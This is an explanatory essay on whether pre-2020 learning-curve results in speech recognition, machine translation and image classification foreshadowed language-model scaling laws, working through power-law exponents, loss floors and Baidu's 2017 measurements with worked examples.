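# Did early scaling results in speech, translation and vision foreshadow the scaling of language models?

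## What a learning curve is and what it means to predict one

In machine learning, a learning curve is a graph of a system's error on unseen data against the amount of data it learned from. Before 2020, researchers in speech recognition, machine translation and image classification noticed that on many of these curves, the error shrinks by the same factor each time the data grows tenfold. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) then reported the same pattern for language models, which predict the next piece of a text and underlie today's chatbots. Such relations are called scaling laws. Before they commit the money, developers use them to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on.

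How far the older results foreshadowed the newer ones depends on what counts as a successful prediction. A researcher in 2017 could have predicted the form of the curve correctly and still been wrong about most of what a developer needs to know.

### What goes on the axes

A training set is the collection of examples a model learns from, such as labelled images, recordings with transcripts, or plain text. Its size, m, is measured in images, hours of audio, words, or tokens (the words and word fragments that software splits text into), depending on the field. Model size is the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

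Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, Kaplan and colleagues estimate about six operations per parameter per token. Running the model forward takes two of these, and calculating how to change each parameter takes about four. A model with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. With the same compute, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text.

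The vertical axis differs between fields. Classification error is the share of test examples that a model labels wrongly. Speech researchers use word error rate. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that separates a transcript from the correct one, divided by the number of words in the correct one. If a speaker says "the cat sat on the mat" and the system writes "a cat sat on mat", it has made two mistakes in six words, an error rate of 33 percent. Character error rate is calculated the same way, with characters instead of words.

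Language models need a different measure, because a sentence can continue in many reasonable ways. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token or label. The loss on a single example is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 6.9 if it was one in a thousand. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small drop in loss can mean a large rise in probability. A fall from 4 to 2 raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 1 in 55 to about 1 in 7.

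Many papers on neural networks use "learning curve" for a graph of error against training steps within a single run. Viering and Loog (2021), in their review *The Shape of Learning Curves*, call that a training curve and keep "learning curve" for a graph of error against the amount of data. Each point on a learning curve in their sense comes from a separate training run, so a good curve takes a lot of compute.

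### The power law and its floor

The form that recurs throughout the literature is

error = a × m^(−b) + floor

Without the floor, the formula is error = a × m^(−b), a power law with coefficient a and exponent b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(error) = log(a) − b × log(m), so a power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The exponent sets how steeply the line falls, and changing the coefficient moves the line up or down without tilting it. Some papers include the minus sign in the exponent itself, but in this formula a larger b always means faster improvement.

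Exponents are easier to understand as amounts of data. To halve the error, m must grow by a factor of 2^(1/b).

| Exponent b | Error left after doubling the data | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 32% | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 81% | 50% | about 10 times |
| 0.066 | 96% | 86% | about 36,000 times |

These are realistic values. Much of the theory of learning predicts exponents of 0.5 or 1. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a study from the Chinese technology company Baidu, measured about 0.3 for speech recognition and 0.066 for language models that predict whole words. At those rates, a speech team with 1,000 hours of transcribed audio needs 10,000 hours to halve its error, and a language team with a billion words needs 36 trillion. The comparison is a little unfair to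 language, because exponents for different measures of error are not directly comparable, and halving a cross-entropy loss is a much bigger achievement than halving a count of wrong characters.

Real learning curves level off above zero loss, because some images carry the wrong label and nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The loss floor, which papers call irreducible loss, is the loss that no amount of data, model size or compute removes. The reducible loss is the rest. For cross-entropy, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, interpret the floor as the entropy of the data (the unpredictability of the text or images) and the reducible loss as the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

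Only the reducible part of the error follows a power law, so only that part forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. A hypothetical classifier might have an exponent of 0.3, a floor of 5 percent, and a reducible error of 40 percent at 1,000 examples. Each tenfold increase in data halves the reducible error, to 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 percent. The observed error, which includes the floor, is 45, 25, 15, 10 and 7.5 percent. On logarithmic axes it falls with a slope of 0.26 between the first two points and 0.12 between the last two, so the curve flattens. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, therefore expect a correct fit to look curved on such a graph, and they warn that leaving out the floor can understate the exponent more than twofold. The bend would be easy to miss, though, with only the first two or three points and some measurement noise.

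### Three regions, and two kinds of curve

The formula also fails when there are very few training examples, where a model does no better than guessing. For a classifier that chooses among 1,000 equally common kinds of object, guessing gives an error of 99.9 percent and a cross-entropy of 6.9. The image models of Hestness and colleagues stayed close to those values until they had roughly 25 images of each kind. With more data, the curve enters the power-law region, where adding examples brings the gain the formula predicts. Eventually it flattens into the floor region.

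The floor region was partly conjecture when Hestness and colleagues drew this picture, because they had reached it only in toy problems. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, required any formula for the whole curve to include both the guessing level and the floor. Forecasting is difficult in practice because a straight line describes only the middle, power-law region. Runs in the guessing region give no basis for a forecast, and runs in the power-law region don't by themselves show where that region ends.

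A learning curve can also flatten because the model is too small. As a model of fixed size is trained on larger and larger training sets, it runs out of capacity, and its error stops falling at a level that depends on its size. Rosenfeld and colleagues observed this for both images and text. Among the speech models of Hestness and colleagues, one with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. On a graph, such a plateau looks just like a loss floor, but a larger model's error falls below it.

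Training several sizes of model on each training set and keeping the best one avoids this problem. The best-fit model size is the number of parameters that gives the lowest validation loss (the loss on data held back from training) for a given training set, regardless of the compute required. Joining the best results for each training set produces a second kind of learning curve, which runs along the lower edge of all the fixed-size curves and stays straight for longer. A fit to one fixed-size curve treats the plateau as a floor and describes how fast that model approaches its own limit, while a fit to the second kind of curve describes how much more data helps when the model can grow too. The two exponents therefore measure different things, though it is easy to compare them by mistake.

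Models differ in architecture as well as size. Before transformers, the standard network for speech and text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence one step at a time and stores information in memory cells. Learned gates control what enters, stays in and leaves these cells. According to *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024), the LSTM's weaknesses include the cells' limited capacity and slow training, because each step has to wait for the one before.

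*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which replaces the step-by-step memory with attention. At each position, the network takes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights computed from their content. This connects distant words directly and lets training process a whole text in parallel. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), all modern large language models are based on this design.

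### Five things an early result could foretell

A measurement from 2017 could match a later curve in some respects but not in others. Five of these need separate checks: the shape of the curve, its exponent, how model size grows with data, how architecture affects the slope, and how well small runs predict large ones. Each needs to be checked against both the transformer language models of 2020 and after and newer measurements in speech, translation and vision.

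The least demanding prediction covers only the curve's shape, namely that error in a new system will follow a power law, perhaps with a floor. Even this can fail. Viering and Loog describe a study of decision trees on 121 datasets in which an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and a power law with a floor in 13. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, includes some in which error at times rises with more data. For deep networks the evidence favours power laws, but Viering and Loog considered them only a good candidate, because the studies they reviewed had rarely tested an alternative.

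Predicting a learning curve requires knowing its exponent as well as its shape. A small mistake in the exponent matters more as the data grows. If the forecast assumes 0.30 and the true value is 0.25, then after a thousandfold increase in data the model's error is 41 percent higher than forecast. Exponents also differ widely between fields. The exponent was 0.3 for speech recognition but 0.066 for language modelling, so an early result could predict the exponent for language models only if it came from language or if a theory linked the fields.

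How model size should grow with data depends on whether the training set or the compute budget is fixed. With a fixed training set and unlimited compute, the question is which model size fits the data best. If that size grows as the data to the power 0.7, ten times the data calls for about five times the parameters. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less text, so a developer wants the compute-optimal allocation, the split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss. A rule for the first problem may not hold for the second.

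How much a curve for LSTMs could tell us about transformers depends on whether architecture changes the slope. If a better design lowers only the coefficient, the two lines are parallel, and whichever network leads on a small training set leads on every larger one. If the exponents differ even slightly, the lines can cross. For example, if one network starts with 20 percent error and an exponent of 0.30, and another with 25 percent and 0.35, the second overtakes the first once the data has grown about 87-fold. Someone who stopped the experiment after a tenfold increase would pick the wrong network. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of two simpler methods, logistic regression and decision trees, in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Whether architecture changes the exponent for neural networks is still an open question. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes that the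 details of architecture and data change the coefficients but not the exponents.

Forecasting large runs from small ones has the most money at stake. A developer who measures the exponent on new, cheap runs does not need speech researchers to have predicted it or anyone to have explained it. The fitted form only has to keep holding beyond the last measured point. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a power law, and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a fit can span before it becomes inaccurate.

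## 1992 to 2017: learning-curve theory and separate measurements in text, speech and images

By 1992 theorists had derived power laws for learning curves, with specific exponents. Over the next 25 years, engineers working on text, speech and images plotted their own learning curves, usually for one task at a time and with a different measure of error in each field. Most of the theoretical exponents were too steep for the large neural networks of 2017, and the measurements did not fully settle the shape of the curve.

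### Why theory predicted exponents of 0.5, 1 or 2

The exponent depends on how one measures error, even for an estimate as simple as a coin's chance of heads. An estimate from m tosses of a fair coin misses the true value by about 0.4/√m on average, which is 4 percentage points after 100 tosses and 0.4 points after 10,000. The exponent is therefore 0.5, as Hestness and colleagues prove in an appendix. If the error is instead the square of the miss, its average is 0.25/m and the exponent is 1.

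*Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto, 1992) analyzes a machine that learns a decision rule from t examples labeled by a "teacher". The machine looks for parameter values that reproduce the teacher's decisions. Amari and colleagues found four kinds of learning curve using the annealed approximation, a shortcut from statistical physics that makes the averages tractable by replacing the average of a logarithm with the logarithm of an average.

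| Labels and machine | Error after t examples | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, only one correct parameter setting | a/t | 1 |
| Correct labels, a whole range of correct settings | a/t² | 2 |
| Noisy labels, machine that always decides the same way | a/√t | 0.5 |
| Noisy labels, machine that decides partly at random | c + a/t | 1, above a floor of c |

Suppose a machine sorts fish into "short" and "long" and has to learn only the cutoff. If the labels are correct, the cutoff must lie between the longest fish labeled "short" and the shortest labeled "long". That gap and the error both shrink roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of labeled fish. The error shrinks faster, as about 1/t², if no fish have lengths near the cutoff, so that a whole range of cutoffs works perfectly. Wrong cutoffs then make up only about 1/t of those still possible, and each misclassifies only about 1/t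 of the fish. If the labels are noisy, no single fish can rule out a cutoff for certain, so the machine has to weigh many examples against each other, and the exponent drops to 0.5.

A year later, Amari (1993), in *A universal theorem on learning curves*, proved that the 1/t result holds for any machine that learns from correct labels to sort inputs into two classes. The error, which Amari measured as an entropy, approaches d/t, where d is the number of adjustable parameters. The architecture matters only through d, so it affects the power law's coefficient but not its exponent. Baidu's researchers reported something close to this from experiments 24 years later. But the theorem describes a machine of fixed size with far more examples than parameters. If a developer doubled the parameters whenever the data doubled, d/t would predict no improvement.

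In *Statistical Mechanics of Learning from Examples* (1992), Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby studied networks with the tools physicists use for large collections of interacting particles. When the weights and the network's responses vary smoothly, the error eventually follows a power law, falling as an inverse power of the number of examples. Without this smoothness, for example when each weight can take only a few values, the error can instead drop suddenly to zero at a critical number of examples.

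Other researchers derived worst-case bounds on a model's error. These bounds are also power laws, but they assume either that some setting of the model fits the data perfectly or that the number of examples far exceeds the model's capacity. Hestness and colleagues found them too loose to be useful in practice.

The classical exponents look reasonable for small problems. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026), 127 graduate students fit power laws with a floor to methods such as decision-tree ensembles and linear regression, on 18 tables of between 303 and 53,940 rows. The median exponent among the good fits was 0.495. Exponents ranged from 0.33 for random forests to 0.83 for linear models, and the exponent for the same method and table varied by about 14 percent between students' implementations. The exponents for Baidu's large neural networks were much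 further from the theory, and Hestness and colleagues suspected that part of the gap came from real data that breaks the theory's assumptions.

### Forecasting without knowing the exponent

In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Labs proposed extrapolating a classifier's performance from small training sets, to avoid training poor classifiers on a full dataset. They used the training error, which is the error on examples the classifier has already seen. As the data grows, the training error rises because a fixed-size classifier can no longer fit every example, while the test error falls towards the same limit. If the two errors approach that limit at the same rate from opposite sides, their midpoint gives the limit, and the gap between them follows a power law.

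Suppose a classifier has a test error of 10 percent and a training error of 2 percent with 1,000 examples. With 4,000 examples, the test error falls to 8 percent and the training error rises to 4 percent. The midpoint between the two errors stays at 6 percent, but the gap halves from 8 points to 4 as the data quadruples, so the exponent is 0.5. With 64,000 examples, the gap should be 1 point and the test error 6.5 percent. Cortes and colleagues tested their method on single-layer and multilayer networks.

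Language-model developers now use recognisably the same procedure, including the floor. But the midpoint method doesn't carry over, because a network with enough parameters can fit its whole training set. Its training error then stays at zero however much data it gets, and the midpoint is just half the test error.

### Text: from confusable words to a trillion-word translation model

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) tested how much existing algorithms would improve with more data. Banko and Brill wanted to build a better grammar checker at Microsoft, and they ran the test before investing in new algorithms. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Nobody had to label examples by hand, because edited text nearly always contains the right word, which can be hidden for the program to fill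 in. They collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used on this problem before, and trained four simple learning methods on larger and larger portions of it.

Accuracy, averaged over ten sets of confusable words, was still rising at a billion words. Banko and Brill described the curves as "log-linear". Their graph plots accuracy on an ordinary axis against words on a logarithmic one, so a straight line means that each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points, which is logarithmic growth. But they use the same term for a second graph, of the learned models' size, in which both axes are logarithmic, so the straight line is a power law. Hestness and colleagues later estimated its exponent at about 0.72, close to the exponent they found for the best-fit size of their neural language models. The resemblance may not mean much, since nobody had searched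 for the best size of Banko and Brill's models, which grew as they were trained on more text.

The error rates for two of the word pairs give a rough estimate of the steepness. As the training data grew from a million to a billion words, the error on "then" and "than" fell from 3.8 to 1.2 percent, and on "among" and "between" from 18.2 to 9.8 percent. If those were power laws, their exponents would be 0.16 and 0.09. Two points can't establish the shape of a curve, but they show that even without deep learning, error on language tasks was already falling far more slowly than an exponent of 0.5 would imply.

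Banko and Brill also found two limits that bear on forecasting. Combining three of the learners by vote beat the best single one on small training sets, but helped little beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest sets. Someone who had tested voting only on the usual amount of data would have recommended it. They also tried to avoid the need for correct labels by having a committee of classifiers label new text. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 percent to 97.2 percent with 100 million words, then fell to 95.9 percent with 500 million. With correct labels, a billion words gave 98.8 percent. A learning curve measured on correctly labeled text evidently doesn't hold for text labeled by classifiers.

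*A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* examined the suggestion that larger collections of text might help the field more than better methods. It measured how often individual words occur in a billion words of text and found that some of these frequencies had still not stabilized. This is a limited objection to relying on more text, because a program can improve on average while its estimates for certain words remain poor. The finding also helps explain why improvement on language is slow, since there always seem to be more rare words and uses to learn.

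*All-word prediction as the ultimate confusable disambiguation* (van den Bosch, 2006) extended the task from a few confusable pairs to every word in a text, which is close to language modelling. It used a decision tree that works much like an n-gram model, a table of how often short sequences of words occur. Accuracy again grew log-linearly with the number of training examples. But accuracy measures only whether the top guess was right, so this curve could not give an exponent for cross-entropy loss.

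The largest text experiments of the time came from machine translation. Statistical translation systems combined a component that learned possible translations from bilingual text with a language model that scored how natural the output sounded. The language model was easier to enlarge because it needed text only in the target language. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google showed that translation quality kept rising as the training text grew, up to a system trained on more than a trillion words. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) used up to 2 trillion tokens to build models with as many as 300 billion n-grams. Some language models of the early 2020s were trained on a similar number of tokens.

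Translation researchers measured quality with BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. According to Saphra and colleagues, BLEU has grown with the logarithm of the training data in every era of machine translation, so each doubling of the text raises the score by the same amount. They find this strikingly similar to the graphs that Kaplan and colleagues published for transformers in 2020. Both sets of graphs show diminishing returns, but the mathematical resemblance is looser because the transformer graphs have loss on a logarithmic axis, while the translation graphs have BLEU on an ordinary one.

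Brants and colleagues also found that their "Stupid Backoff", a crude way to score word sequences missing from the table with little computation, approached the quality of a much more careful method as the data grew. Saphra and colleagues describe a similar pattern with grammar. Building in linguistic structure often improved small translation systems. Google tried the promising ideas at full scale, but its statistical system remained a lookup table of phrases to the end. In these cases the better method's advantage shrank with scale, so the methods' learning curves differed by more than a constant factor.

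In *Prediction of Learning Curves in Machine Translation* (2012), Kolachina and colleagues compared several families of curves for forecasting BLEU from small samples of bilingual text. They chose a power law that approaches a ceiling, score = c − a × m^(−b), where m is the sample size and c is the ceiling. A ceiling makes sense because BLEU can't exceed 100, while a logarithm has no upper limit. But over the range of sample sizes that most translation teams could obtain, a logarithm would also have fit the data reasonably well.

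### Speech: does the line bend?

In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners*, Moore (2003) extrapolated the error curves of existing speech recognition systems to estimate how much transcribed speech they would need to match people. The estimate was many times more than anyone hears in a lifetime, which Moore took as a sign that something was wrong with the approach.

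*Deep Speech 2* (2015) provides a check on that forecast. It compares the word error rate of Baidu's neural speech recogniser, trained on about 12,000 hours of English, with that of paid online workers who transcribed the same clips. On two sets of newspaper sentences read aloud, the recogniser's error rates were 3.6 and 5.0 percent, and the workers' were 5.0 and 8.1 percent. The recogniser also made fewer errors on the easier of two audiobook sets, but slightly more on the harder one. On recordings from buses, cafés and streets, its error rate was 21.8 percent, against 11.8 percent for the workers. Moore's estimate was therefore far too high for clean read speech, but the recogniser was still well behind human listeners in noisy places. The extrapolation had assumed the technology of 2003, and neural networks later changed the learning curve.

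The Baidu team also trained one network design on random portions of its English data and measured the error on two development sets, one of regular speech and one of noisy speech. Each slope in the table below, calculated from the published error rates, is the exponent of the power law that would connect that row to the row above it.

| Hours of audio | Error, regular speech | Slope | Error, noisy speech | Slope |
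|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | | 50.97% | |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 0.33 | 22.99% | 0.35 |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 0.24 | 20.41% | 0.17 |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 0.22 | 15.90% | 0.27 |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 0.17 | 13.59% | 0.23 |

The researchers concluded that the error falls as a power law, by about 40 percent for every tenfold increase in data. The 40 percent figure is accurate for the second tenfold step, from 1,200 to 12,000 hours, but in the first step the error fell by more than half. A pure power law would have a constant slope, but the slope drops from 0.33 in the first step to 0.21 in the second for regular speech, and from 0.35 to 0.23 for noisy speech. The slope declines steadily for regular speech, while for noisy speech it fluctuates within the last tenfold step with no clear trend.

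Adding a floor fixes most of this for regular speech. A power law with an exponent of 0.46 and a floor of 5.6 percent passes through the points at 120, 1,200 and 12,000 hours and gives 11.6 and 9.5 percent for the two points in between, almost exactly what Baidu measured. A straight line on logarithmic axes from the first point to the last has an exponent of only 0.27 and misses the 1,200-hour result by nearly 2 percentage points. Extrapolated to 120,000 hours, the curve with a floor predicts an error rate of 6.6 percent, while continuing the slope of the last tenfold step gives 5.2 percent.

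The network had 68 million parameters throughout, so 5.6 percent is not necessarily the best that any recogniser could do. Some later accounts give its size as 38 million, but that figure belongs to one of the networks in a separate comparison of model sizes. In that comparison, which used the full dataset, a network with 70 million parameters had an error rate of 8.4 percent on regular speech, and one of the same type with 100 million had 7.7 percent. The limited capacity of the 68-million-parameter network therefore probably explains some of the bend. But replacing the last point in the table with the 7.7 percent result still gives a slope of only 0.25 for the second tenfold step. This substitution is rough, since the larger networks also differed in how they handled their input and output.

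The error on noisy speech was 1.6 to 1.8 times the error on regular speech throughout, so the two curves run roughly parallel. Harder recordings seem to raise the coefficient much more than they change the exponent. The Baidu team suspected that the variety of the data mattered as much as the number of hours, and that adding new speakers would reduce error more than adding random clips, but it lacked the speaker labels to test this.

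### Images: logarithm or power law?

Image researchers had improved their networks for years while training them on the same million images from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) studied the effect of training on 300 times as many images. They used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection with 18,291 categories. Software had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong.

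Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer network on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million of these images and on the whole set. They then trained each version further on COCO, a much smaller benchmark for finding and naming the objects in a picture, and recorded its detection score, which runs from 0 to 100. Unlike an ordinary learning curve, their results relate the amount of data in the first stage to the score on a different task. They found that the score "grows logarithmically" with the number of first-stage images, and they saw the same pattern when the second task was to outline objects pixel by pixel.

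Later surveys repeated the claim, among them *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021). Hestness and colleagues thought it curious, given the power laws they were finding themselves. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile than they look. A power law can be written as

a × m^(−b) = a × e^(−b × ln m) ≈ a × (1 − b × ln m)

and the approximation on the right, which is a logarithm, is good as long as b × ln m is small. With a shallow slope, that remains true over a very large range of data.

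Sun and colleagues report scores of 31.9 for 30 million images and 36.8 for 300 million. A logarithmic curve fits these two points, and so does a power law if the error is defined as the distance from a perfect score of 100. The power law's exponent is just 0.032.

| Images in the first stage | Score on the logarithm | Score on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 30 million | 31.9 | 31.9 |
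| 100 million | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| 300 million | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| 3 billion | 41.7 | 41.3 |
| 30 billion | 46.6 | 45.6 |
| 3 trillion | 56.4 | 53.1 |

Within the range of the experiment, the two curves never differ by more than 0.2 points, which is too little for a measurement of this precision to tell them apart. Other choices in the experiment had larger effects. Training for 4 passes over the data rather than 2.6 raised the score by 0.7 points, and so did using all the categories rather than about a thousand, a difference that Sun and colleagues treated as negligible. The curves differ by a full point only at around 30 billion images, a hundred times as many as Google used. The logarithmic curve must eventually fail because it exceeds the maximum score of 100, but only at around 10^21 images.

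A steep power law would have been distinguishable from a logarithm much sooner. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times the data halves the error, and a logarithmic curve matched to that first drop would reach zero error after the next tenfold increase. Confusing the two curves is therefore a particular problem in fields where progress is slow, such as language. It also limits what a good fit can prove. *How much data do you need?* (2024) describes later work in which the exponent that best fits the measured part of a curve can differ considerably from the one that extrapolates best.

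An earlier study had trained networks on 100 million photographs from Flickr and found that the detection score levelled off. Sun and colleagues attributed this partly to the photographs but mainly to the use of smaller networks. Their own tests supported this explanation. Going from ImageNet to 300 million images gained about 1.9 points with a 50-layer network and 3 with a 152-layer one. They also warned that their results probably understated the value of data, because they had chosen their settings from experience with a million images and had to stop after 4 of about 10 planned passes through the full set. Those 4 passes took 50 graphics processors two months. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) used a version of the same collection with nearly 3 billion images and got a better model without making the network larger.

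### What a well-read researcher could believe in mid-2017

By July 2017, when Sun and colleagues released their paper, a researcher who had followed this work could be confident that most systems would keep improving with far more data than people normally used. Whether the researcher expected that improvement to follow a power law or a logarithm depended partly on their field. The difference hardly mattered for planning the next tenfold increase in data in a slow-moving field, but it might matter for planning the next thousandfold increase.

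Guessing the exponent for a neural language model would have been much harder. Theory predicted 0.5 or 1, and the text experiments suggested something several times smaller, but their results were counts of wrong words or translation scores, not the cross-entropy loss of a neural network. A careful reader might have guessed 0.1 or 0.2 from Banko and Brill's results on word pairs. That guess would have been roughly right about the pace of improvement, but the reader would have had no good argument for it.

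There was even less evidence about model size. Both the Baidu speech team and Sun and colleagues drew their learning curves with one size of network and tried other sizes only on the full dataset. Their results showed that large datasets need large models, but not how large, and left the cause of any bend in the curve uncertain. It was also unclear whether a better method keeps its advantage as the data grows. Amari's theorem gave some reason to think that architecture does not change the exponent, whereas experiments with voting and Stupid Backoff gave practical examples of advantages that faded. Settling this would require finding the best model at every training-set size, with several architectures and in more than one field.

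## 2017: Baidu's measurements in four fields

In December 2017, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu's laboratory in Sunnyvale, California, released a study that searched for the best model at every training-set size in four fields. They concluded that error falls as a power law of the amount of training data in all four. They also concluded that a better architecture or optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) lowers the error but doesn't change the exponent of the power law, and that the best-fit model size grows more slowly than the data.

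Earlier experiments had mostly covered one field at a time. Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* describes this paper as "arguably" the start of the modern study of scaling laws. The paper provides plenty of evidence for its first conclusion but much less for the other two.

### How the team measured a curve

For each field, the team picked an architecture that had recently achieved the best published results and a dataset that would still be useful at a hundredth or a thousandth of its size. They shuffled the data so that a small sample would resemble the whole, then cut it into training sets they called shards. Each shard was roughly twice the size of the one before, for example 0.1 percent of the data, then 0.2 percent, then 0.4 percent. They scored every model on one validation set, which shared no examples with any shard.

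The team first reproduced the published result. In most fields, they then switched off regularization, the techniques that discourage a network from memorizing its training examples, because these can reduce a network's effective capacity. On the smallest shard, they trained networks with different numbers of layers and widths and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. For each larger shard, they guessed how much bigger the best network should be, tried random combinations of settings around that guess, and again kept the network with the lowest loss. They usually also varied the batch size (how many examples the network processes between updates) and the learning rate (how large each update is). Finally, they plotted the best networks' errors against shard size on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line.

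This took about 50 years of GPU time, and the longest single run lasted six weeks. Baidu's earlier speech curve came from a network of fixed size, so it could bend because the network was too small. A search at every shard largely rules out such bends, as long as the search is good enough.

Hestness and colleagues' character-level language models processed only the first 150 characters of each sequence, so the team counted only those characters as data.

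### The exponents

| Data | Architecture | Measure of error | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation, 130 million tokens | LSTM encoder and decoder with attention | Share of wrong tokens | 0.128 |
| Words, up to 40% of the Billion Word collection | LSTM with 2 or 4 layers | Cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Words, same collection | Recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | 0.070 |
| Characters, up to 4% of the same collection | Recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | 0.094 |
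| ImageNet, up to 800 images in each of 1,000 categories | ResNet | Top-1 error | 0.309 |
| ImageNet, same images | ResNet | Top-5 error | 0.488 |
| ImageNet, same images | ResNet | Cross-entropy | 0.350 |
| Speech, up to 11,940 hours | Deep Speech 2 | Character error rate | 0.299 |
| Speech, same recordings | Encoder and decoder with attention | Character error rate | 0.296 |

The Billion Word collection, a standard set of English text, actually holds 0.78 billion words, according to *Language Modeling at Scale* (Patwary, Chabbi and colleagues, 2018). A recurrent highway network reads text one step at a time, as an LSTM does, but passes each step through several layers before moving on. A ResNet is an image network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers, which makes very deep networks trainable. The translation model and the second speech model add attention to recurrent networks, while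 the transformer uses attention in place of them.

Theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1 for most problems. In the table, only the exponent for top-5 error is close to 0.5. Hestness and colleagues describe top-5 error as an irregular measure because it is not a true distance between the prediction and the correct label. They concluded that the exponent probably depends on the problem or the data, and that researchers would have to measure it.

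The paper used a single dataset for each field, though, so its experiments can't separate what is typical of a field from what is peculiar to one dataset. Its figure for speech comes from Baidu's collection of English recordings, and the word and character models learned from samples of the same text.

### Three exponents from one set of image models

The ImageNet results show how much the exponent depends on the choice of measure. Top-1 error is the share of images whose correct label isn't the network's first choice, and top-5 error is the share whose correct label isn't among its first five. Cross-entropy is calculated from the probability the network gave to the correct label, whatever its rank.

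Halving top-1 error takes about nine times as much data (an exponent of 0.309), halving cross-entropy about seven times (0.350), and halving top-5 error about four times (0.488). All three figures come from the same images and architecture. Top-5 error falls fastest because the networks learn to get the right label into their first five guesses faster than they learn to put it first.

Several comparisons between fields are less reliable than they look because the exponents describe different kinds of error. The exponents for speech (0.299) and images (0.309) are close, but the first is based on wrong characters and the second on wrong labels. Using top-5 error would have made the image exponent much larger. Translation has a larger exponent (0.128) than word prediction (0.066), but the translation figure is based on wrong tokens and the word prediction figure on cross-entropy.

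Even when both are measured by cross-entropy, the loss falls with an exponent of 0.350 for images and only 0.066 for words, so the measure can't be the reason that language models improve so slowly. Part of the reason could be that text is inherently unpredictable and so has a high loss floor, which flattens a line fitted without a floor. But to bring the exponent for words up to 0.350 over the measured range, the floor would have to be about 3.3, just under the loss of roughly 3.6 that the fitted line gives for the largest shard. Unless the models were already that close to the floor, language has the shallower slope even after allowing for one.

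### Why translation gave both 0.3 and 0.128

The translation experiments produced two kinds of exponent, which differ greatly in size. The team first trained networks of fixed size, to match as closely as possible the conditions in the theory of Amari and colleagues, which predicts an exponent of 0.5 for a single model. They measured classification error, the quantity used in the theory, and took the median result of several runs with different random starting points. A network with 17 million parameters gave an exponent of 0.360, and one with 48 million gave 0.300. Both fits included a constant for the error that remains when the network runs out of capacity, and both matched the measurements to within 0.6 percent.

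The team then took the best result for each shard, from networks of any size, and fitted a power law without a constant term to them. The exponent dropped to 0.128.

The two results are compatible. For a curve of the form a × m^(−b) + c, the slope on logarithmic axes at any point is

slope = b × (a × m^(−b)) / (total error)

The slope of a fixed-size curve at any point is its exponent multiplied by the share of the error that more data can still remove. Where the curve touches the best-fit curve, the two have the same slope. If that slope is 0.128 throughout, the 17-million-parameter network was the best choice when more data could still remove about 36 percent of its error, and the 48-million-parameter network when more data could still remove about 43 percent. A developer who always uses the best size therefore moves to a bigger network long before the smaller one stops improving, and never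 gets the full benefit of the steeper slope.

That accounts for the gap only if the best-fit curve is a straight line, and Hestness and colleagues are cautious on this point. They write that the exponent would be about 0.128 "if we project forward", because the measured errors drifted above the trend as the training sets grew. They attributed the drift to networks that were running out of capacity and were harder to train well, but an error floor could also produce it.

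It is hard to tell the straight line from a curve with a floor. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019), a follow-up by three members of the team, gives the line's coefficient as 3.06, which puts the error at about 50 percent for 1.3 million tokens, 38 percent for 13 million and 28 percent for 130 million. A curve with an exponent of 0.3 and a floor of 20.5 percent passes through the first and last of these points and gives 35.5 percent for the middle one, about two percentage points lower. At 1.3 billion tokens, the line predicts an error of 21 percent and the curve 24 percent.

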